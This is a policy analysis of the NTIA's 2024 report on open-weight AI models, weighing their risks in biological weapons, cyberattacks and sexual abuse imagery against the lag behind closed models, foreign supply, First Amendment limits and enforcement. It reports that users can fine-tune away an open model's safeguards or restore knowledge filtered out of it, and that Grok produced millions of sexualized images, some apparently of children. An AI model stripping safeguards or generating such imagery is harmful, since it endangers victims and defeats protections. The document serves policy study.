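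The second condition is hard to apply to harms that small models cause. If a model with 1 billion parameters can already make abusive images, a larger model may add nothing to the problem, and a rule for large models would not solve it. NTIA still discussed these harms, and said it was extrapolating from small models to the larger ones in its inquiry.

### A rising baseline

One objection to NTIA's third condition is that each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose officials would step in only if a model added at least 5 incidents a year. Ten developers could each publish a model that adds 4, and the models would together add 40 incidents a year without any one reaching the limit.

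NTIA recognized part of this problem. It warned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another equally unsafe one. But it did not explain how to reconcile this warning with a condition under which the second model might be judged to add no risk.

A fixed baseline would keep earlier releases from automatically making later ones look harmless. Kapoor and colleagues use one in their second and third steps, which describe risks and defenses in the absence of open models. Officials could also choose a date, such as the start of 2024, and measure the combined effect of everything published since.

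Officials still need the third condition when deciding whether to restrict a new model. If ten dangerous models are already on people's computers, blocking an eleventh model with the same ability will not make anyone much safer, however the first ten got there. Officials therefore need to compare a new model with existing weights to judge what restricting it would achieve, and with a fixed baseline to judge whether the series of releases has gone too far.

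### Evidence that comes after release

The other main objection, which NTIA conceded in its report, is that proof of danger may arrive too late. Researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, and their results are of little help in predicting how much risk the next model will add. NTIA warned that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might therefore appear only after its release, when it could no longer be recalled.

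Stability AI helped release the image generator Stable Diffusion to the public in August 2022. By the time Thiel and his co-authors published their analysis of its use for child abuse imagery in June 2023, users had their own copies. Kapoor and colleagues accepted that people would keep misusing models already in circulation even if later ones had reliable safeguards.

Officials can get some evidence earlier by testing the best closed models before open ones catch up, a kind of early warning that NTIA recommended. Developers can also run worst-case tests before they publish a model, as Google did with Gemma. These tests mostly help with the fourth step of the academics' method, and they cannot show how many people will misuse a model or how well society's defenses will work.

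The objection is more serious for some harms than for others. Waiting for real cases is tolerable for many kinds of online fraud, but not for biological weapons. The Working Group's idea of adjusting delays to the risk accounts for this difference better than a single standard of proof for every kind of misuse.

### Biological weapons

In January 2024, RAND published a well-known study of whether language models help people plan biological attacks. Christopher Mouton and colleagues recruited teams of about three people to play malicious groups. In the main comparison, 12 teams worked on four fictional scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two language models, which RAND did not name. The teams had up to seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to plan an attack. Experts then scored each plan for biological and operational feasibility.

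The scores of teams with and without a language model were statistically indistinguishable, and the experts did not consider any of the plans workable. The models gave some troubling answers, but these mostly matched information already on the internet.

With only 12 teams, RAND could have detected a large effect but might easily have missed a modest one. The study also tested planning on paper, not laboratory work. Because it compared language models with the internet, it provides evidence on NTIA's second condition but almost none on the first, the difference between open and closed models.

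In a larger experiment the same month, OpenAI gave biology questions to 50 experts and 50 students, half of whom could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a 10-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Kapoor and colleagues cited both studies and added that access to information might not be the main obstacle to an attack.

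NTIA went further and wrote that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with such weapons than public information did. This was a confident conclusion to draw from two small bodies of data, and NTIA mentioned Google DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold in a footnote as a possible counterexample. It was more worried about biological design tools than about language models, because design tools can produce new information while language models mostly repeat what people have written. It also noted that an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill.

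The evidence on closed models changed in 2025. Anthropic added stronger protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic technical training make a weapon. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, noted that several companies had added safeguards because their tests could not rule out such help.

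Those decisions weaken NTIA's statement as a guide to later models, although they do not prove that the companies' models were dangerous, since the companies acted on uncertainty. They also make NTIA's first condition easier to meet, because much of the added protection consisted of monitoring and filters on services the companies controlled, while users can cheaply remove an open model's safeguards. Open models have since overtaken those closed models of mid-2025 on general benchmarks.

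A laboratory trial gave a more reassuring result. In the summer of 2025, the research organization Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without language models on tasks that represented part of the work of producing a virus. Four people with the models and five without them completed the core tasks. People with the models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

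So few people finished that the trial could not have detected a moderate difference in the main result. The trial is still better evidence than a written plan, because it tested the practical skills that NTIA and the academics thought might be the real obstacle. It also supports their doubts about how much a novice could do with information alone, at least with the models of mid-2025, which were considerably less capable than later ones.

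OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss in August 2025 came closest to what the academics had asked for, because they compared the model with both closed and open models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a version fine-tuned for biology and cyberattacks did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "high" level of danger. The fine-tuned version may have been slightly more capable in biology than open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, but it was not a substantial advance.

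The comparison with o3 was reassuring about the absolute level of danger, as far as the tests could measure it. The comparison with other open models shows how the baseline rises. A slight increase over DeepSeek counts as a small marginal risk under NTIA's third condition, but it does not measure how much risk DeepSeek and its successors had already added. OpenAI also tested only what its own staff could achieve in 2025, and attackers may later find better methods for the same weights.

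Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters and removed text about biological threats from the data for some of them. The filtered models lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects. They also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge with 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text. This was more than ten times the resistance of earlier safeguards added after training.

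This is the best evidence so far that a developer can publish a model's weights without including every ability the training data might have given it. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a prompt or through a search tool. The method also depends on knowing what to remove, and the researchers tested it on fairly small models.

Excluding training data has worked less well for biological design tools. The developers of Evo 2, a successor to Evo, again left out data on viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. James Black and colleagues reported in 2025 that they could restore some of the missing ability by fine-tuning the model on a limited amount of viral data. Evo 2's largest version has 40 billion parameters, so it exceeds NTIA's minimum size, unlike the original Evo. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, only 3%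 of 375 biological AI tools in one survey had any safeguards.

### Cyberattacks

In early 2024 there were signs that criminals were using open models, but little evidence that the models made much difference. NTIA cited a report from the security company CrowdStrike that Meta's Llama 2 may have helped attackers steal employees' login details. The agency thought phishing and other kinds of deception might be the largest added risk in the near term. Hackers already had many free tools, and some might not bother to learn a new one.

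The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reached a similar view in January 2024. It expected that finding and exploiting software flaws would depend on human experts for a while, so AI would mainly help attackers who were already skilled. Academic researchers had shown that some closed models could hack websites without human help, which suggested that open models might later do the same.

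By 2025 attackers were leaving more of the work to AI. That November, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 targets, with AI doing 80% to 90% of the work. As in OpenAI's earlier case, the attackers used a closed model, and the provider discovered them and shut down their accounts.

Defenders gained as well. In one competition, an AI system identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report's experts could not say whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss did worse than o3 at cyberattack tasks.

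On November 24, 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

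This finding fills part of the gap that Kapoor and colleagues identified in their fourth step, because it shows that enough attackers use open models for officials to notice. It also casts doubt on their assumption that the balance between attack and defense would not change dramatically. Organizations that are slow to install updates have less time to do so when attackers can search for weak targets cheaply and continuously.

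It does not show how much of the increase is due to open weights. Some attackers used illegally resold access, so they might have managed without open models, though perhaps at a higher price or with a greater chance of losing the account. To estimate the marginal risk, officials would need to know how many attacks relied on each kind of model and how easily the attackers could have switched. The NCSC's finding that ordinary precautions still work is a reason to spend money on defense regardless of the marginal risk.

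### Sexual abuse imagery and deepfakes

Commenters concerned with abusive images could cite harm that was already happening. Thorn described offenders who turned innocent pictures of children into sexual ones and used them for extortion. Some children were making such images to bully others.

This harm appeared so early partly because a person only has to generate an abusive image and send it to do damage, whereas someone who learns about a virus from a chatbot still has to do difficult laboratory work. The image generators were also small. Kapoor and colleagues noted that many could run on an iPhone or a MacBook, which made their spread practically impossible to stop.

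Such images existed before open models. People had long used Photoshop to make them, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualized images of women. Open models let people fine-tune a generator on pictures of a particular person, and people without technical skill could then use it. NTIA also found that artificial child abuse imagery had mostly been unrealistic, such as cartoon-style images, while the new images could pass for photographs. Offenders could make enough of them to overwhelm the police and online platforms' moderators.

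NTIA therefore concluded that open models had increased the risk compared with both closed models and older technology. This was its firmest finding of marginal risk, but it concerned image generators such as Stable Diffusion, which were too small to fall within the inquiry's official scope. Two days after the report came out, the German company Black Forest Labs published FLUX.1, an open image model with 12 billion parameters, which put it above the size threshold. A size threshold would now cover some new image models, but people could still use the smaller ones it leaves out.

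The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) warned of political deepfakes and feared that AI systems would later train on AI-made disinformation. Access Now, a digital rights group, warned that malicious users could remove a model's safeguards and produce disinformation and abusive language in bulk. Both groups also saw some benefit in openness. According to the Open Source Initiative, EPIC thought open weights might allow more independent evaluation and competition, and Access Now wanted NTIA to consider how AI was increasing the power of large technology companies.

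The evidence that open weights made political deception worse was weaker. The fake recording of President Biden that discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire in January 2024 came from a proprietary voice-cloning tool. In India, campaigners used open models to send voters personalized videos, but according to some accounts after the election, the feared confusion did not happen. NTIA concluded that open dual-use models might not make political deepfakes substantially worse, since people could already make them with closed models. Researchers also disagreed about whether cheaper content mattered much when getting people to see it was harder than making it.

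Closed models can cause sexual harm too. The fake images of the singer Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024 came from a closed generator. Around the beginning of 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok had it undress people in photographs on a much larger scale. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. A closed model is safer only if its provider chooses to prevent abuse. But xAI could restrict Grok after the outcry, which Stability AI could not do with Stable Diffusion.

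The number of abusive images and videos has continued to grow. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse material, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. It is unclear from these totals how much open models contributed, but the increase supports NTIA's expectation that the problem would worsen as the technology improved.

Some developers have tried to prevent this when they build their models. Thorn and All Tech Is Human's *Reducing the Risk of Synthetic Content* describes a working group that the two nonprofits organized with leading AI companies in July 2023 to agree on safeguards against child sexual abuse. A Thorn progress report for the year to April 2025 covered OpenAI as well as Mistral AI and Stability AI, which publish weights. Such commitments can improve new models, but they depend on each company's cooperation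 and do not change older models.

Congress acted downstream, as the Stanford signatories had recommended. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images. Since May 2026, online platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law applies whether the image came from an open model, a closed model or a camera. Kapoor and colleagues had doubted how well such laws would work, because people can share images anonymously or through encrypted messages that platforms cannot read.

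## Whether a restriction on American weights could work

Forbidding an American developer to publish a dangerous model would achieve little if people could soon download an equally dangerous one elsewhere. The value of a restriction depends on how quickly open models catch up with closed ones, what foreign developers publish, and whether the government could impose and enforce the restriction. The commenters disagreed about all three.

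### How quickly open models catch up

NTIA called the lag between closed and open models the "policymaking runway" because officials can use the time to prepare. Commenters gave very different answers when NTIA asked how long the lag was.

| Commenter | Estimate in early 2024 |
|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy | About 1.5 years |
| Unlearn.AI, which makes AI software for clinical trials | 6 to 12 months |
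| Stability AI | A fall from about 28 months to 8 or 10 |
| Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI | No general or reliable estimate is possible |

Stability AI based its figures on particular pairs of models. By its count, EleutherAI's open model GPT-J approached OpenAI's GPT-2 about 28 months after GPT-2's release. Llama 2 rivaled GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, after about eight months, and Falcon-180B exceeded it after about ten. Among image generators, Stable Diffusion approached OpenAI's DALL-E 2 within about four months.

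The fall from 28 months depends heavily on the choice of dates. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and published its full weights that November, so the public had the model after nine months. The eight-month figure for Llama 2 appears to count from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. But OpenAI had offered an earlier GPT-3.5 model since March 2022, according to the model database of Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress. Counting from then gives 16 months.

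GPT-4 was a year old when comments closed, and no open model had matched it. In July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4 came out, Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B and described the model as competitive with GPT-4. That gap is close to the Center for AI Policy's estimate.

The choice of test also matters. Stability AI relied on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which small models also did fairly well. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) used a composite measure instead and found that open models did not close the gap with GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, a year after Llama 2 had supposedly done so. Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI were therefore right that no single number would be enough, but a range would still have been useful to NTIA.

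Researchers now measure the lag regularly. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index and posts later findings on its *Open-weight models* page. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), runs its own tests of Chinese models. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, covers a model that was probably the most capable open one when it came out. The UK's AI Security Institute, AISI (2026), has concentrated on hacking ability. Two individuals have also compared open models with earlier closed ones: yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*.

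| Measured by | Open model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best available on each day from January to May | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Leading open models | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
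| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |

Some of the differences come from the definition of catching up. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This rule is generous to open models because test scores are uncertain, so an open model can count as level while scoring slightly lower. The Chinese model Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, but their margins of error overlap widely. When Epoch AI required the open model to score higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

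Different tests can also produce different results for the same model. Using an index from the company Artificial Analysis, yaroslavvb found GLM-5.2 level with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which was released in March 2026. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025.

Open models tend to lag further behind on private tests. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* puts them 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. One likely reason is that developers can practice for a public test, or accidentally include its questions in their training data. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 75% on a public programming test and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a programming test that CAISI had kept private, they scored 42% and 78%. Secrecy may not explain all of the wider gap, since the private test also involved a different task, translating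 whole programs from one programming language to another.

Developers' own claims are even less reliable. DeepSeek presented V4 Pro as roughly level with the leading models, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, while CAISI put it eight months behind.

A general score can also mislead officials about a specific danger. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of designing web pages. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly worse than the latest closed models at hacking.

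Stability AI had advised NTIA to assume that open equivalents would follow closed models quickly, and they did. Withers had predicted that the lag might grow, because training was becoming more expensive, leading developers were publishing less about their methods, and the best training data was no longer public. He was partly right. Epoch AI found that the average lag rose slightly, from three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four in early 2026. Some waits in the earlier period were long, such as the one for an open match to GPT-4. Withers was more clearly right about developers' incentives. Meta, which he had singled out for its commitment to publishing ever more powerful models, offered its Muse Spark model of April 2026 only as a service, but Chinese developers kept the lag short.

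A lag of a few months can be valuable if officials use it. AISI described the lag in hacking ability as time to prepare, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have open ones without the same safeguards. The lag is measured from a closed model's release, so officials who can test the model earlier have longer to prepare. But the White House's voluntary reviews of models for cyber risk covered only certain closed models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Such reviews can warn of abilities that open models will soon have, but they do not delay an open model's release.

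### Foreign supply

Many supporters of open weights argued that if American companies stopped publishing, foreign ones would take their place. They could already point to Mistral, a French company, and Stability AI noted that the Abu Dhabi government had funded Falcon-180B, then one of the largest open models. On this view, American developers would lose users and influence, and the restriction would not keep powerful models from anyone.

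Withers argued the opposite, that American weights were helping the country's rivals. Everyone can use a published model, but a country with weaker models of its own gains more from it. He noted that when the Commerce Department tightened its controls on chip sales to China in 2023, it specifically mentioned dual-use foundation models. Published weights could undermine those controls. Leading Chinese laboratories had also used the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama to build models of similar quality.

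One such model was Yi-34B, which the Chinese start-up 01.AI released in November 2023 with an architecture based on Llama's. It scores 117 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 113 for the largest Llama 2, which has twice as many parameters. The margins of error overlap, but Yi-34B was evidently not much worse than Llama 2.

01.AI trained its own weights but borrowed Meta's design, which the company had also described in research papers. This is good evidence that American openness helped Chinese developers, but weaker evidence for restricting weights, because the government would have had to restrict the papers too. Withers acknowledged that ideas about architecture and training can have a more lasting effect than any one set of weights, but added that publishing the weights necessarily reveals the architecture.

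If the government had stopped Meta from publishing Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, the public might have waited roughly five months for an open model of that standard. DeepSeek published DeepSeek-V3 that December, and in DeepSeek's own tests it was generally stronger than Meta's model. The wait would have been longer if DeepSeek's progress depended on Meta's.

In December 2026, the same calculation gives a delay of zero. Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's open model Ergo 177 days behind. Judging by general test scores, blocking Ergo would have withheld a weaker model than one people could already download. Blocking an American model with an unusual specialty, such as biological design, could still cause a delay.

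The prediction that others would publish anyway held. In November 2025, CAISI observed that a growing number of Chinese companies were developing models at the open-weight frontier. Their models were also getting powerful results from fairly little computing. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained V4 Pro with about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the 10^26 threshold in Biden's order. That threshold would not have covered DeepSeek's leading model even if it had applied to the company.

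As Chinese models took the lead, the national security worry in Washington shifted from China using American weights in 2024 to Americans using Chinese ones by 2026. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) warned that the American focus on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reported that two senior House Republicans later urged President Trump to support low-cost American models.

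The Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party gave the most detailed statement of the new worry in a joint report on November 20, 2026 (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The report followed a seven-month investigation and examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the companies had used Chinese open-weight models for customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory.

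The chairmen found that American companies chose Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best American systems. They compared this to how American phone companies bought equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE despite an official warning in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace that equipment. The chairmen thought AI models would be harder to remove, since a company can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. They wanted the government to support American alternatives and to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

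The comparison with Huawei is imperfect because a company can run a downloaded model on its own computers without any connection to the developer, who then cannot spy through it in the usual way or switch it off. The chairmen had a stronger argument when they warned that a model may have hidden behavior that ordinary tests miss. They also conceded that much of the use was hard to track, so their three examples do not show how common it was.

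The chairmen were also concerned about dependence, and cited researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding." Withers had suggested making foreign users depend on American models in a similar way while the American lead lasted. The United States kept that lead in closed models but lost it in open ones.

The chairmen also argued that Chinese models were no longer "safely six months behind" in areas such as hacking. They cited an American developer's finding that GLM-5.3, the newest open model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in hacking ability. The two estimates are fairly close, and the model's abilities are a more serious matter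 than the exact gap. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for about $1,000 each.

American policies other than restrictions on weights may affect the foreign supply of models. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from closed American models. Training a model on another model's answers, called distillation, does not require access to the weights, so restricting American weights would not have prevented it. If Chinese progress depends partly on distillation and imported chips, American companies and officials can slow it by policing accounts and restricting chip exports. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that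 such measures could increase the Chinese lag to as much as nine months. That would be a longer delay than most restrictions on American weights could produce.

### The First Amendment

Stability AI argued that restricting weights might also be unconstitutional. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop people from publishing something instead of punishing them afterwards. Stability AI thought a restriction would be unlikely to survive in court if its aims were unclear, the harms it was meant to prevent were speculative, or it covered too much.

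The argument rests on disputes over encryption in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The government controlled the export of encryption much as it controlled weapons, and told him he needed a license. In 1996 a federal judge ruled that the program's source code was speech. Three years later, in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, because it gave officials too much discretion and applicants too little chance of a prompt hearing in court. Stability AI quoted the panel's comparison of the system to a rule requiring mathematicians to get a license before publishing equations.

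*Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than this suggests. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case before more judges, and the government relaxed its rules before they could decide it. Another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, did hold in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order barring a website from posting a program that broke DVD copy protection. The judges accepted that the program was speech, but allowed the government to regulate what it did when someone ran it.

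None of these cases concerned model weights, which are harder to call speech than source code is. The *Bernstein* panel emphasized that programmers read source code to exchange ideas, and it left open whether compiled code deserved the same protection. Nobody can read weights the way programmers read source code, so GitHub's comparison of weights to a compiled software library weakens the constitutional argument against a restriction. A developer could answer that researchers study weights to learn how models work, and that publishing them contributes to science. A court might accept this and still uphold a restriction aimed at what a model can do.

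Judges also consider danger. In 1979, a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. The First Amendment is a strong argument against requiring a license for every large model. A restriction on a few models that had demonstrably helped people make weapons, with clear criteria and quick access to a court, would have a much better chance of surviving a challenge, though the outcome is uncertain. The government did not restrict the publication of weights after the inquiry, so Stability AI's prediction remains untested.

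### Enforcement

A restriction would be easiest to enforce before anyone published the weights. Few American companies can train a leading model, and officials know who they are. These companies have offices, customers and money to lose, so most would probably obey.

Keeping weights within a chosen group is harder. In February 2023, Meta gave the first Llama model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online for anyone to download. Stability AI alluded to such a leak when it told NTIA that a model's actual distribution may differ from the intended one. Stability AI was arguing against legal definitions based on how many people have a model, but weights could also leak in the same way under structured access if researchers receive copies instead of using the model on the developer's computers.

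The government could order an American hosting site to remove weights that are already public, but users could still download them from a foreign site such as ModelScope, which the Chinese company Alibaba runs, or through a file-sharing protocol such as BitTorrent. Removing a model from the main sites would make it harder to find and would deter law-abiding companies from using it, but would do much less to stop criminals or foreign governments.

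Takedown demands may work better on large models that run in commercial data centers, as NTIA noted. Officials might persuade a few cloud companies to refuse a dangerous model, but they cannot inspect every home computer, and home computers can soon run models that perform as well. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best models from a year or less before.

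A lasting restriction would therefore need the agreement of other countries, above all China. Governments have agreed on software controls before, but slowly. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which more than 40 countries coordinate export controls, does not include China. In 2013, its members added "intrusion software" to their control list, and security researchers objected that the definition would also cover their legitimate work. Stability AI cited the American effort to renegotiate the definition, which produced an amendment in 2017. Correcting that one definition took four years among mostly friendly governments, while open models now catch up with closed ones in well under a year.

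China may restrict some weights for its own reasons. Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. New licenses also require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Epoch AI's database lists several of Alibaba's stronger models, including Qwen3-Max, as available only through an API. But Moonshot promised to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro within two weeks of its launch. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored above all but one of the closed models it was compared with on the Artificial Analysis index. If Chinese developers stopped publishing such models, American open models would again be among the best available, and restricting them would have much more effect.

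## What the July 2024 report recommended and what was carried out

In its July 2024 report, NTIA considered whether the government should restrict the publication of model weights, monitor open models and prepare to act if they became dangerous, or accept and perhaps promote openness. It recommended monitoring and preparing to act. The government mostly lacked the staff, tests and money that monitoring would take, and President Biden, to whom NTIA addressed its advice, had dropped out of the presidential race nine days before the report was published.

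### The three options

| Option | Possible measures | Advantages, according to NTIA | Costs, according to NTIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict weights | Bans on wide distribution, export controls, licenses, compulsory staged release | Malicious users and hostile states find it harder to build on American models | Less transparency and research; investment and talent may move abroad |
| Monitor and prepare to act | Tests, audits, research, thresholds for action | The public keeps the benefits while officials gain time to hire experts and can aim at specific risks | High cost to the government; burdens on companies, especially small ones; possible exposure of trade secrets |
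| Accept or promote openness | Leaving the market alone, or subsidies and favorable purchasing rules | Least regulatory burden; more access for small businesses and academics | Officials learn less about the risks; dangerous models could spread widely |

NTIA's best example of a useful restriction was limiting models trained on biological data, because this might make a biological weapon harder to build. It expected narrow restrictions like this to have fewer downsides than broad ones. But it also recognized that restrictions on dual-use foundation models would not cover the image generators people used to make sexual abuse material, which were too small to qualify, and that other countries could publish whatever American developers withheld.

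NTIA warned that the monitoring program it recommended could drain public money without reducing the risks much if badly run.

The third option combined two policies, doing nothing and helping open models. NTIA's objection that officials would learn too little applies mainly to doing nothing, since a government can both subsidize open models and test them. NTIA suggested subsidies alongside monitoring, and singled out the National AI Research Resource as a promising way to provide them. It also kept restrictions available for later. The three options therefore overlapped more than they appear to. The main disagreement was over what developers should be free to do while officials gathered evidence.

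### Why NTIA chose monitoring

NTIA found too little evidence to justify restrictions in 2024 or to rule them out in the future. It could not tell, for example, whether open weights helped attackers more than defenders in cybersecurity, or whether they advanced safety research more than they increased misuse. Models were also changing too fast for officials to use the effects of existing models to predict those of the next generation.

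Uncertainty could equally justify holding powerful models back, as MIRI wanted, but NTIA gave two further reasons for letting developers publish them. It argued that a prohibition would make it harder to collect the missing evidence, because researchers, companies and regulators learn about open models by using them. It also described its approach as consistent with a long American policy of supporting wide access to digital technology.

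In effect, NTIA put the burden of proof on those who wanted restrictions. It thought officials should consider stepping in once the added risks "substantially outweigh" the added benefits, and that limiting access would require significant evidence.

The argument about evidence is weak for biological weapons. No one should publish a model's weights to find out whether it can help someone start a pandemic, and tests of closed models could supply much of the same information. NTIA's own plan relied heavily on such tests.

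### The three steps

NTIA recommended first collecting evidence. Officials would standardize tests, fund research inside and outside government, and help independent researchers get access to some closed models. They would focus mainly on closed models that were ahead of the best open ones, to anticipate what open models would soon be able to do.

They would also keep a list of risks, including unlikely ones. For each risk, they would choose indicators to watch, a threshold for each indicator, and possible responses if the indicator reached it. An indicator could be technical, such as how well an AI agent can manipulate the world outside the chat window, or social, such as how many people use a system or how easily someone can buy a dangerous material.

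The second step was to compare the evidence with the thresholds, including by tracking how far open models lagged behind closed ones. NTIA listed ten factors that could help officials decide which models to watch, among them the training data, the number of people a model affects and its results on particular tasks. Computing power could serve as a first filter. NTIA wanted the government to hire lawyers and social scientists for this work as well as engineers.

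The third step was to act on the results. At the extreme, the government could forbid all public access to a model, even through an API. It could also let people use a model online but not download it, and order hosting platforms to keep the weights off their sites. Or it could leave the model unrestricted and address the harm elsewhere, for instance by restricting laboratory materials or improving the filters that catch fraudulent emails. NTIA expected such downstream measures to be the most effective in many cases.

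NTIA's publicity emphasized the milder parts of this plan. NTIA titled its press release "NTIA Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation" and described its recommendations as "embracing openness." In the full report, NTIA also recommended tougher measures, including mandatory audits of certain closed models where the government had the authority to require them. It also wanted officials to decide which dual-use foundation models should be tested before developers published the weights, and to make the results public as far as possible.

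A fact sheet from NTIA (2024) and a short web summary, NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, both mentioned that the government might one day restrict access to models. Neither mentioned compulsory audits or testing before release, so anyone who read only these summaries would not have learned that NTIA wanted some demanding measures much sooner than any such restrictions.

The audits would have applied mainly to developers of closed models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of the report's most intrusive proposals concerned closed models, although it is best known for sparing open ones. NTIA did not say whether the tests of open models would be compulsory or what would happen to a model that failed.

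### A worked example

In an appendix, NTIA showed how a decision might work, using the risk that AI helps someone inside the United States to make and use a weapon. Officials would watch two indicators, the level of expertise a person needs to make the weapon with the model's help, and how easily that person can get the materials. Together these select a cell in a grid:

| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctoral degree |
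|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local store or internet search | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Specialty supplier, no legal restrictions | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Specialty supplier, light regulation | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| Specialty supplier, heavy regulation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers stand for possible responses:

- 0: do nothing;
- 1: limit both the publication of weights and the use of closed models, for certain kinds of model;
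- 2: make certain materials harder to obtain;
- 3: add security controls when customers fine-tune closed models on certain data, such as biological or chemical data.

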